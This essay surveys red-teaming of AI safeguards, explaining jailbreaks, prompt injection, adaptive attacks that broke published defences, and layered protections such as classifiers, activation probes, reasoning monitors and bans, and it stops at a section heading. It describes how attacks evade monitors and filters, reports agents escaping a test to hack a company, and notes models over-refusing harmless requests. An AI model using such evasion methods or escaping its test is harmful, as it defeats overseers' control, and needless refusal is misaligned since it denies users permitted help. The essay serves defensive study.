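# Attackers, defenders and unseen attacks in the red-teaming of AI safeguards

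## Safeguards, attacks and the order of moves

Red-teaming of AI safeguards means attacking an AI system's protections to find weaknesses before malicious attackers do. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from helping with harmful requests, such as a request for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A red team is the group of people or programs that attacks the system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes red teaming as a "structured testing effort" that often uses adversarial methods to look for flaws.

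A developer has to choose and release a safeguard first. An attacker can then study it, fail a few times and come back with a better attack. Researchers disagree about how much this order matters. Some think it gives the attacker a lasting advantage, since defences keep breaking under serious attack. Others think a developer can still guard a few very dangerous topics if it gives up on guarding everything equally well. Still others think it is too crude to class safeguards as broken or unbroken, and would rather measure how much money, time or computation an attacker spends to find an attack that works.

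### Safeguards and the attacks on them

Safeguards sit in different parts of a system. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate model that checks whether an input or output is harmful and can block it. Monitoring searches usage records for signs of abuse, and account bans shut out people found abusing the system. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, refusal training and classifiers would count as system safeguards, which apply to people who already have access, while bans would count as access safeguards, which keep people out. The scheme also includes maintenance safeguards, which are meant to keep the others effective as new attacks appear. A developer can combine several of these into layered safeguards, so that an attack must get past all of them.

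Safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. A system that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless, so the defender can choose only safeguards that customers will tolerate.

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. This makes it far more useful to an attacker, who can find it once and then ask many follow-up questions.

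A prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party hides in content a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the model. NIST traces the weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel, so the model can treat text meant only as information as a command. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for certain attacks by the user.) *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, who may lose private data or find files deleted. The two problems call for different safeguards, but researchers test both in much the same way, and evidence about one often appears in arguments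 about the other.

Red-teaming results are usually reported as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attack attempts that work or the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt works. The two can differ greatly. If 1% of attempts succeed and the attacker can make a hundred independent attempts at each request, the first rate is 1% and the second is about 63%. Either figure could honestly be reported as the attack success rate.

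### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how the output would shift under each small change to the input. The attacker can use these gradients to guide the search for an attack. With black-box access and scores, the attacker can send any input but sees only numbers attached to the possible outputs, such as the probability of each candidate word. The attacker can use these numbers to tell whether a failed attempt came closer than the one before. With black-box access to outputs only, the attacker sees just the finished text and can't tell from a flat refusal whether the attempt nearly worked or was hopeless.

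Developers have some say in which of these an attacker gets. NIST lists withholding scores and capping the number of queries among the measures that may make attacks harder, and warns that they can also get in the way of good uses. But the barrier is lower than it looks. Against image classifiers, according to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker can also work out an attack on a substitute model and carry it over to the real target. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make convenient substitutes, since they come with white-box access by default. (Their users can also alter them and strip out the safeguards, which is a different problem.)

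An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence that inserts punctuation into prompts at learned positions, describes three attackers: one who does not know that a defence exists, one who knows that a defence is running but not its details, and one who knows the exact rule and can optimise against it. A safeguard might do well against an attacker who is unaware of it but fail badly against one who knows the rule.

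Cryptographers long ago decided that designers should plan for an attacker who knows everything about a defence except the key. This is the modern form of a principle set out in 1883 by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German who wrote on military ciphers. He wrote that a cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The reason is practical, because a leaked key is short and easy to replace, while an army that relies on a secret design has to build and distribute a new one after a leak.

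Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to AI defences. It works well as a rule for testing but less well as a description of how companies operate. Most safeguards have nothing that corresponds to a key. If a classifier has a blind spot, the blind spot is the secret, and the developer cannot replace it quickly, as they could a leaked key. Companies also keep some details private, and NIST lists limiting public information among the measures that may slow attackers down. A developer can test a classifier on the assumption that everything about it has leaked and still not publish it.

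### The game, stated formally

Let *d* be the safeguard the defender chooses, from the set *D* of safeguards that it can afford and that its users will tolerate. Let *a* be an attack, from the set *A* of attacks that fit within the attacker's budget. Write *L*(*d*, *a*) for the loss, the harm done when attack *a* meets safeguard *d*. In the simplest case the loss is 1 if the attacker gets the help and 0 if not. The defender picks *d*, the attacker sees it and picks the *a* that does most damage, and so the best the defender can secure is

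$$\min_{d \in D} \; \max_{a \in A} \; L(d, a)$$

For each safeguard, find the worst attack on it. Then choose the safeguard whose worst attack is least bad.

Moving second cannot hurt the attacker in this game. After seeing the safeguard *d*, he can still launch any attack he would have launched blind, and he usually does better because he can drop an attack that *d* happens to stop. This assumes that studying the safeguard has no drawbacks. If it uses up budget or alerts the defender, who then gets to move again, the attacker loses something by looking, and much of the debate about real systems is over how much he loses.

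A fixed test set measures something else. It is a list of attacks collected beforehand and not adjusted to the defence under test. If the list contains *n* attacks, the test reports

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(d, a_i)$$

which is an average over known attacks, where the defender's real exposure is a maximum over all affordable ones. Provided the listed attacks are within the attacker's means, the average can never exceed the maximum, and it can sit at zero while the maximum sits at one. It also tends to shrink for a bad reason. Developers often build a safeguard with the published attacks in front of them, and a low score may then show only that the safeguard has learned the list. What the list leaves out is any unseen attack, that is, an attack of a kind the defender did not have when building the safeguard.

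In *AlcaTRAz*, a recent example, Reš and colleagues tested a defence on 33 open-weight models against 22 types of jailbreak, grading the answers from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance). The most common grade was 10 without the defence and 2 with it, and the defence had little effect on answers to harmless questions. But the attacks were fixed and had been written for undefended models. Reš and colleagues are unusually candid that the experiment therefore measured only the unaware attacker, and they claim no robustness against one who knows the defence's rule. The drop from 10 to 2 is useful evidence about people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet, but almost no evidence about how well the strongest attack would do.

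The standard remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted against the particular defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets out a strict version, in which the attacker starts work after the defender has specified the defence completely and starts again, with knowledge of the change, if the defender then alters anything. The paper also recommends scoring each input by the best of several attacks on it. If two attacks each break a different half of the inputs, the defence appears 50% robust when the results are reported separately, but an attacker who uses both breaks every input.

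People who use the same formula can still disagree about the attacker's budget, and therefore about which attacks belong in *A*. Athalye and colleagues see no point in capping the attacker's computation artificially. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, they do not count the first defence as more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly accept that a defence may rest on computational difficulty, as ciphers do, but not on difficulty that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in a day. Anyone who cares mainly about how much time and computing power it takes to break a defence will object that most would-be attackers do not have a cluster, or a day to spare.

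### Ten routes, nine of them blocked

A toy example shows how much the outcome depends on these assumptions. Suppose there are ten routes to a harmful answer and the defender can block only nine, perhaps because too many harmless users need the tenth. The attacker gets the answer if he tries the open route.

| Situation | Working | Chance that the attacker gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test on known, blocked routes | 0 of 9 | 0% |
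| Attacker knows the open route | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Open route secret but permanent, ten tries | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Open route secret but permanent, ban after three failures | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Open route redrawn at random for each try, one try | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Open route redrawn, twenty tries | 1 − 0.9²⁰ | 88% |
| Open route redrawn, ban after three failures | 1 − 0.9³ | 27% |

The first two rows describe the same safeguard on the same day. A developer who tested it on the known list would report perfect protection, even though an attacker who knew the design would succeed every time.

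The outcome depends on who moves first. If the attacker had to commit to a route before the defender chose what to block, the defender would block that route and lose nothing. If the defender chose first, the attacker would take an open route and win every time. Choosing what to block at random gives the defender a result between these two. The defender sets the odds of blocking each route, and the attacker is assumed, following Kerckhoffs's principle, to know the odds but not the draw. Equal odds are the defender's best choice, because with any others the attacker would take the route most likely to be open. The random draw serves as a secret key, so the defender can publish the design without helping the attacker.

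Retries then remove most of the gain. A 10% chance of success is tolerable for a single attempt, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker who can try twenty times without penalty. The ban restores the protection by limiting the number of tries, and it is only slightly less effective when the secret route is permanent (a 30% chance of success) than when it is redrawn (27%). The two cases differ in what happens after an attacker succeeds. A permanent opening, once found, works every time for everyone the attacker tells, much as a universal jailbreak does, whereas finding today's random opening doesn't help anyone find tomorrow's.

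Bans work only if attackers can't easily get more accounts. If each try has a 10% chance of success, an attacker with seven accounts and three tries on each has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer also needs a way to tell attacks from accidents. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, an innocent user will be blocked three times in every 300 requests on average, so a developer who bans users after three blocks will ban its most frequent legitimate users. Because secrecy, retries and bans all change the balance between attacker and defender, a success rate that doesn't account for them is hard to interpret.

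### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers faced the same problem before chatbots were common. From 2013, they studied adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to see that still cause a classifier to mislabel them. They proposed a large number of defences, many with impressive test results.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attack, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow gradients, and these seven defences had, by design or by accident, made the gradients useless without removing the underlying weaknesses. Using attacks fitted to each defence, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

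One of the six defences bears directly on the ten routes. It resized and padded every image at random before classifying it, and its designers' strongest attack still left accuracy at 32.8%. The designers had dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised over the distribution of random changes and brought accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Picking a new open route at random each time protects a system only if no single input can get through every route, and here some inputs could.

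The claims made for the remaining two defences held up. Both used adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly searches for damaging alterations to the training images and trains the classifier to label the altered images correctly. The better known of the two comes close to solving the min-max problem directly, since it trains on the worst alteration its search can find. On a standard set of small photographs it still got only 47% of attacked images right, though that result is more useful than a claim of 80% that later attacks disprove. Training against one kind of alteration also gave limited protection against others.

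Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that defences can fail even after their developers have tested them against adaptive attacks. They report that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took thirteen recent defences from the main conferences, almost all of them tested adaptively, and circumvented all thirteen. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own, so the attack was not really adaptive.

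Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample. They aimed to cut each defence's accuracy well below the published figure, though not always to zero, and they allow that some of the underlying techniques may have merit. Their more lasting finding is that no single attack strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If they are right, a standard set of strong attacks is not an adequate test either, because a new defence can pass it and still fail against an attacker who has read its source code.

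Language models widen the defender's problem in at least one respect. The image researchers had agreed on what counted as an attack. In many of these tests, no pixel could change by more than about 3% of its range. This gave *A* a clear boundary, and attacks within it still broke the defences. A jailbreak can be any text, over any number of turns, so nobody can set such a boundary for language models. Yet many designers of language-model defences went back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve of those defences and broke all of them.

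## The case that attackers keep the advantage

The view that attackers will keep winning draws on that record and on several arguments about why defenders have done so badly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put it most pessimistically in *Position*, warning that another decade of research on attacks and defences may bring no meaningful progress for language models. Nasr and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Position*, are more hopeful. They think stricter testing could lead to reliable defences, and they accept that even a weak filter stops some unsophisticated attackers. But neither group thinks the usual defences stop a determined attacker.

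### Why attackers might keep winning

Nasr and colleagues point out that security differs from most of machine learning, where a system that has partly memorised its training examples still does some good on new cases. An attacker who has studied a safeguard can pick a case unlike anything its designers considered, which is why moving second is so valuable.

The attacker also needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to stop them all. Nasr and colleagues therefore do not call a defence robust if any one of their attackers beats it, however well it did against the others. Rando and colleagues make the same point by separating average cases from worst cases. They grant that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they think that the worst case has barely improved and that a rare success does more harm as models become more capable.

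Some researchers answer that language models are in one way easier to defend than image classifiers. A classifier has to label every picture correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for explosives, in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

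The argument that an attacker needs only one opening is strongest when a single success achieves the attacker's goal, as when an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser) sends a private file to a stranger. It is weaker when the attacker needs many successes, because someone who needs thirty answers to finish a project has to get past the safeguard thirty times, unless they have a universal jailbreak.

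Small weaknesses matter more when attackers can retry. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers were not obviously running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues add that even a low rate is a real risk when agents may read thousands of outside messages a day.

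If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries. The competition results suggest that retrying is less effective than this. No attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded for 24 of the 37 harmful behaviours that counted towards the results. If every behaviour had been equally vulnerable and people had spread their 12,000 attempts on the model evenly, only about seven would have remained unbroken. People did not spread their attempts evenly, so the comparison is rough, but it looks as though the weaknesses were concentrated in some behaviours and retrying helped little with the others. The steady count of successes may also overstate the attackers' success, since the organisers removed exact duplicates but not near-copies.

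An attack that one person discovered often worked on other behaviours and models. Near-identical versions of a single template succeeded on 21 behaviours and nine models. When the organisers reran successful attacks on other models, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. But none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model that was much easier to break, worked on Opus, so attackers who practise on a weaker model may learn little about how to break a stronger one.

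As the ten-route example suggested, random defences do not solve the problem of retries. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) shows through experiments that randomness can even make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

Rando and colleagues particularly emphasize that the space of possible text is large and hard to search for attacks, and that there is no agreed boundary on what counts as one. With images, algorithms could follow gradients to something close to the worst attack. That is harder with text because there is no formal definition of a harmful answer to aim at, and because words are discrete, so an algorithm cannot adjust a word by 1% as it can a pixel's brightness. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as very inefficient and close to random.

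Poor search hurts defenders more than attackers. Attackers can fall back on human ingenuity, using role-play, long conversations and persuasion tricks that work on people. Defenders can no longer run a standard program to find their own worst weakness, so they tend to train against attacks that somebody has already found.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The largest test of these arguments is the study by Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They released it in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues later presented it at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer-security conference. They chose twelve defences from four families:

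- Prompting defences add text to steer the model. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt that an algorithm has tuned against known jailbreaks.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) adjust the model itself, using examples of attacks.
- Filtering defences (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) put a separate classifier around the model.
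- Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. Data Sentinel gives a detector a secret task and sees whether the incoming text distracts it. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent still takes the same action, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: gradient methods, reinforcement learning (which trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding its successes), automated search, and people. All four repeatedly propose candidate attacks, score them, select the best and update their approach. For each defence, the researchers tried only the attackers they thought most likely to work.

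They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office and travel tasks while an outsider tries to redirect it. The adaptive figures below give the share of scenarios in which automated search, usually limited to 800 queries, found at least one working attack.

| Defence | Family | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
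| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | As low as 1% | Over 95% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | As low as 1% | Over 95% | 69% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | Does not apply |
| Protect AI | Filtering | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Filtering | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 71% |

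The 2% for MetaSecAlign comes from its designers. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, so it couldn't be added to GPT-5 Mini. For the filters, MELON and the undefended agent, the first two results columns are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 1% for the two prompting defences is a best case. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack got past Spotlighting in 28% of scenarios and Prompt Sandwiching in 21%, not far below its 30% success rate with no defence.

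The other four defences did no better. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests and the gradient attack on 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. The attacker got past Data Sentinel every time, although its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The attacker also made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

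Some of the gap between the fixed and adaptive columns must come from extra tries, since the fixed attack gets one attempt at each scenario and the search gets up to 800. But successful searches usually took far fewer. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, their median number of queries before the first success was 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The highest median for any combination was 110, for MELON with GPT-5 Mini.

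The result looks less uniform in the last column. Fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, and adaptive search failed in about half the scenarios when Spotlighting or PIGuard protected it. Nasr and colleagues believe the search would have succeeded more often with a larger budget. That is plausible, given how the other models fared, but the researchers did not test it.

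PIGuard was the most resistant of the eight defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that a filter of this kind would stay as resistant once a developer had relaxed it enough for normal use.

### Separating adaptation from effort

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), measures more cleanly how much adaptation itself contributes to an attack's success. It tested eight defences against prompt injection: three detectors, four ways of changing the input, and one form of extra training. The tests used two agents built on small open-weight models and 100 test cases, half aimed at direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half at stealing data.

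Without defences, ordinary injections succeeded in 56% of cases against the weaker agent, built on Vicuna-7B, and in 9% against the stronger, built on Llama3-8B. Most of the defences lowered both rates, in one case cutting the weaker agent's to 12%. Zhan and colleagues then adapted an attack to each defence, and success rose above 50% for every defence tested on both agents. They tested only six of the eight defences on the stronger agent, because the other two did not suit its design. The stronger agent therefore did far worse under adaptive attack with a defence than under ordinary attack without one.

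Two of the eight defences are designed to disrupt attacks written by an optimising program. For each of these, Zhan and colleagues compared two optimised attacks, only one of which took the defence into account. The first defence rewords incoming text before the agent reads it. On the stronger agent, the attack that ignored this defence succeeded in 8% of cases, and the attack adapted to it succeeded in 54%. The second defence blocks text that looks statistically unnatural, and the corresponding figures were 22% and 61%. Both attacks used optimisation, so most of the difference probably comes from adapting the attack to the defence.

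Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. Their attacker could see inside the agent, the detectors and the prompts, which an outsider attacking a commercial service cannot do. They broke each defence separately and never tried several together. They also optimised only for the agent's first action. When stealing data took two steps, the adaptive attack helped greatly with the first and much less with the second.

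The same pattern appears when the attacker can alter the model itself. Several research groups have tried to build open-weight models that resist malicious fine-tuning, further training meant to remove a model's safeguards. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 such defences and designed one adaptive attack that broke defences of every type in the survey. They concluded that the defences had hidden the route to harmful behaviour without removing the behaviour. Athalye and colleagues had found a very similar problem in image classifiers eight years earlier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warned that most proposed defences were soon found to have been tested incorrectly or incompletely.

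### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues recruited human attackers through an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, the agent had an ordinary task and the participant had to slip in a harmful one. The organisers did not tell participants which model they were attacking or whether a defence was running. Participants could, however, watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which is more than most outsiders would see.

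Nasr and colleagues report that people beat every challenge. They collected 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Most individual submissions failed, however. MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5, the share rounds to 0.0% with or without the Protect AI filter, so any success there would have taken a great many submissions. In other challenges, the defended agent did worse than the undefended one. The share for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Differences in who attempted which version could explain this, so these rates are a poor guide to which defence is best.

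The researchers could compare people directly with automated search on 29 scenarios. Collectively, people succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. People also needed fewer queries, sometimes as few as 50, while the search was allowed up to 800.

This comparison favours the humans because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, often out of hundreds, while the search had only one run at each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped the search considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So a good automated attacker already performs about as well as a committed individual, but not as well as a crowd.

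Attacks on language models rely on human skill, which makes them more like attacks on ordinary computer systems than attacks on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues note that programs outdid people at fooling image classifiers, while the best attacks on computer systems have usually come from human experts aided by software. If that continues to hold for language models, a developer who tests only with programs will miss weaknesses that a crowd of outsiders would find. Few people will have the skill to carry out some of the strongest attacks until somebody shares a working one.

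### From broken defences to a lasting advantage

These studies show convincingly that the defences they tested were weaker than their designers had claimed. It is much less certain that they show attackers will keep the advantage over deployed systems.

Nasr and colleagues did not set a tight budget for attacks, and they say they were testing only whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 separate sessions of five attempts against each target, starting from a proprietary model with no safety training. An outsider would have to find a substitute, perhaps an open-weight model. Even if every result in the study is correct, the defences could still be worth having for the trouble they cause attackers.

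The researchers answer that a test against a poorly equipped attacker measures the attacker's limits rather than the strength of the defence. They make an exception for defences as hard to break as a good cipher, but a defence that graphics processors can break in a few days is far weaker than that. The equipment is ordinary and the amount of work is fixed, so anyone willing to run the processors for that long can break the defence.

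This is a good answer if the worry is a government or a well-funded criminal group, but it is less persuasive about people who would give up after an afternoon. The paper's own query counts arguably support its case better than the comparison with ciphers, since a defence that usually falls within fifty queries isn't much trouble for anyone to break. But those counts leave out every scenario in which the search failed, and the search was good at using each failed attempt to improve the next.

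The tests also gave attackers more information than they would usually have in real use. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, they gave the search each filter's verdict and confidence score, which it used to measure its progress. A commercial service would seldom reveal so much. But people in the human competition got past the filters without such scores. Nasr and colleagues also attacked MELON without giving the search any knowledge of how MELON worked. On one model, this succeeded in 76% of scenarios, compared with 95% for an attacker who knew the design fully, so secrecy helped only a little.

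Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues also saw the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers therefore describe their results as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns.

Most of the targets were also single research defences. Model Armor is a commercial product, but none of these experiments tested a company's full set of layered safeguards, with monitoring and account bans to penalise failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking filters does not solve the problem, because their attacks still got through when they combined several protections. Their detailed results show that a second layer did make attacks harder, even without bans. MetaSecAlign alone fell in 96% of scenarios, after a median of 37 queries where the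 search succeeded. With PIGuard added, it fell in 64%, and the median rose to 93. That failure rate is still high, and the agent completed only 38% of its ordinary tasks, down from 73%.

Rando and colleagues raise a different concern about complicated commercial systems: outsiders cannot test them properly, especially when companies change them without notice. They agree that layers of protection and some secrecy have clearly helped to shield users from harmful content. But a system may appear secure simply because nobody has been able to examine it. This is a fair reason to distrust a company's claims, though it is not evidence that the system is weak.

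Perhaps the most important gap is that Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. One of these is CaMeL, which five of the researchers who broke the twelve defences helped to create. The team skipped these designs because its attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios it had selected. If the agent has already fixed its list of actions, an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a new one.

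But an agent cannot plan many tasks this way, because it has to read something before it knows what to do next. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes its own defence, reports a comparison using an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With CaMeL, none of four fixed attacks worked, but the agent completed only 38% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 58% when it had no defence. IPIGuard, a looser design that lets the agent look things up freely while it works, raised completion to 74% but let through about 3% of the fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker might succeed much more often against IPIGuard. CaMeL's zero is more reassuring, because it follows from the design and not only from the choice of attacks. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such systems on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

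Designs that base the system's plan on the user's request weaken the general claim that attackers must win, but only for prompt injection. They don't protect against jailbreaks, because the user who makes the request is the attacker.

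## The case that defenders can protect a few dangerous topics

Jailbreaks need other defences, and some researchers now think those defences can work for a handful of topics. One is Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI companies' safeguards and ranks them on a public leaderboard. Gleave has studied attacks on machine-learning systems for a decade, and for most of that time he argued that attackers would win. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he now thinks defenders with the right tools have the advantage against one kind of misuse, in which someone gets detailed help with a harmful project over many turns of conversation.

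### Why long exchanges favour the defender

An attacker can beat an image classifier by flipping one label, but Gleave points out that someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to understand his request and then keep giving him useful answers for thousands of words. At any point the model might refuse, or a monitor reading the conversation might end it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about people without scientific training. They can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, so they need reliable answers, detailed enough to follow, for nearly every step of the project. In tests at Anthropic, the most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If each step of a real project had the same 60% chance, someone would have about a 0.6% chance of getting full detail on all ten steps of a ten-step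 project.

Sharma and colleagues offer their own version of this calculation only as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent, but they are not for someone with a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic aims its defences mainly at universal jailbreaks. Gleave thinks universal jailbreaks may get too much of the attention, since one answer to the right question could do a lot of harm. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic described the jailbreak that led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

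Gleave acknowledges that a persistent expert with enough resources can still find a universal jailbreak for even the best-protected models, though it takes his own team weeks. His claim also does not cover open-weight models.

Gleave worries most about work that has both good and bad uses, above all in computer security. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the commercial ones refused to help. Gleave thinks developers should allow many such requests and accept some misuse.

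In biology, developers can refuse far more than they need to. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to another model. That is annoying, but few paying customers depend on such answers. Developers can't refuse as broadly in computer security, because they earn much of their money from coding, and code for an attack can look very similar to code for an ordinary product. They can give vetted users fuller access, but for everyone else they have to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones much more precisely.

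Gleave is less hopeful about what happens in biology once a safeguard fails. AI might eventually help people rewrite vulnerable software, but nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses, and even a quickly designed vaccine needs trials and factories. He therefore sees the safeguards mostly as a way to give people time to prepare in other ways.

### Six places to catch an attack

A developer can check for misuse at six points, from the model's training to the history of the user's account. Companies combine these checks in different ways and publish few details about how they do so.

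Refusal training builds the safeguard into the model itself, so no second model has to run alongside it. The model reads the whole conversation and can often decode disguised text that would get past a smaller filter. But retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so a developer can't use it to close a new gap quickly. Some companies have put a lot of work into refusal training. OpenAI, for example, trained one model to find attacks and another to resist them, and repeated the process as both improved. Gleave says the best models are now hard to jailbreak even with every other safeguard switched off.

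An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It can stop an attack before the model writes anything harmful, but it checks only the request and may miss a question that the attacker has encoded or broken into pieces. The developer has to pay to run the classifier on every request, but retraining it is much cheaper than retraining the main model, so the developer can adapt it when a new attack appears.

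The next layer monitors the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text before choosing the next word. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to classify the text as harmful or harmless. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as a sign of harm. Since the model already computes the activations, a probe adds almost no computation.

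Another monitor can read the model's written reasoning, which many current models produce before they answer. Gleave has found this surprisingly useful. An attacker can often get a model to accept a disguised question and give a disguised answer, but the model usually still reasons in plain words in between. Even when his team can jailbreak a model, he says, "it's really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing" it is about to do. If he could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads the reasoning and the answer together. His second choice would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which also gives the monitor more to read.

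This layer requires extra computation, both for the reasoning and for the monitor. The case for it here rests on Gleave's experience as an attacker, without published success rates. The layer also depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. At a recent FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that developers at least tell each other before training a model that reasons in some other form, but people worried about trade secrets resisted even this.

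An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished. It can catch a harmful answer even if the question looked innocent, but it may miss one written in code words if it hasn't read the question. Checking repeatedly as the answer grows takes more computation, and the developer can't take back words that the user has already read. In one of Anthropic's tests, a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

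Account review looks for patterns across conversations, such as a user who keeps setting off the classifiers. It can reveal an attack that looks harmless one message at a time and help a developer decide whether to trust someone with an ambiguous request. But the developer has to keep and examine people's histories, and often acts only after the harmful exchange has ended. Bans are also easy to evade at present. Anthropic bars people in China from opening Claude accounts, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has one.

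### Google's probes for Gemini

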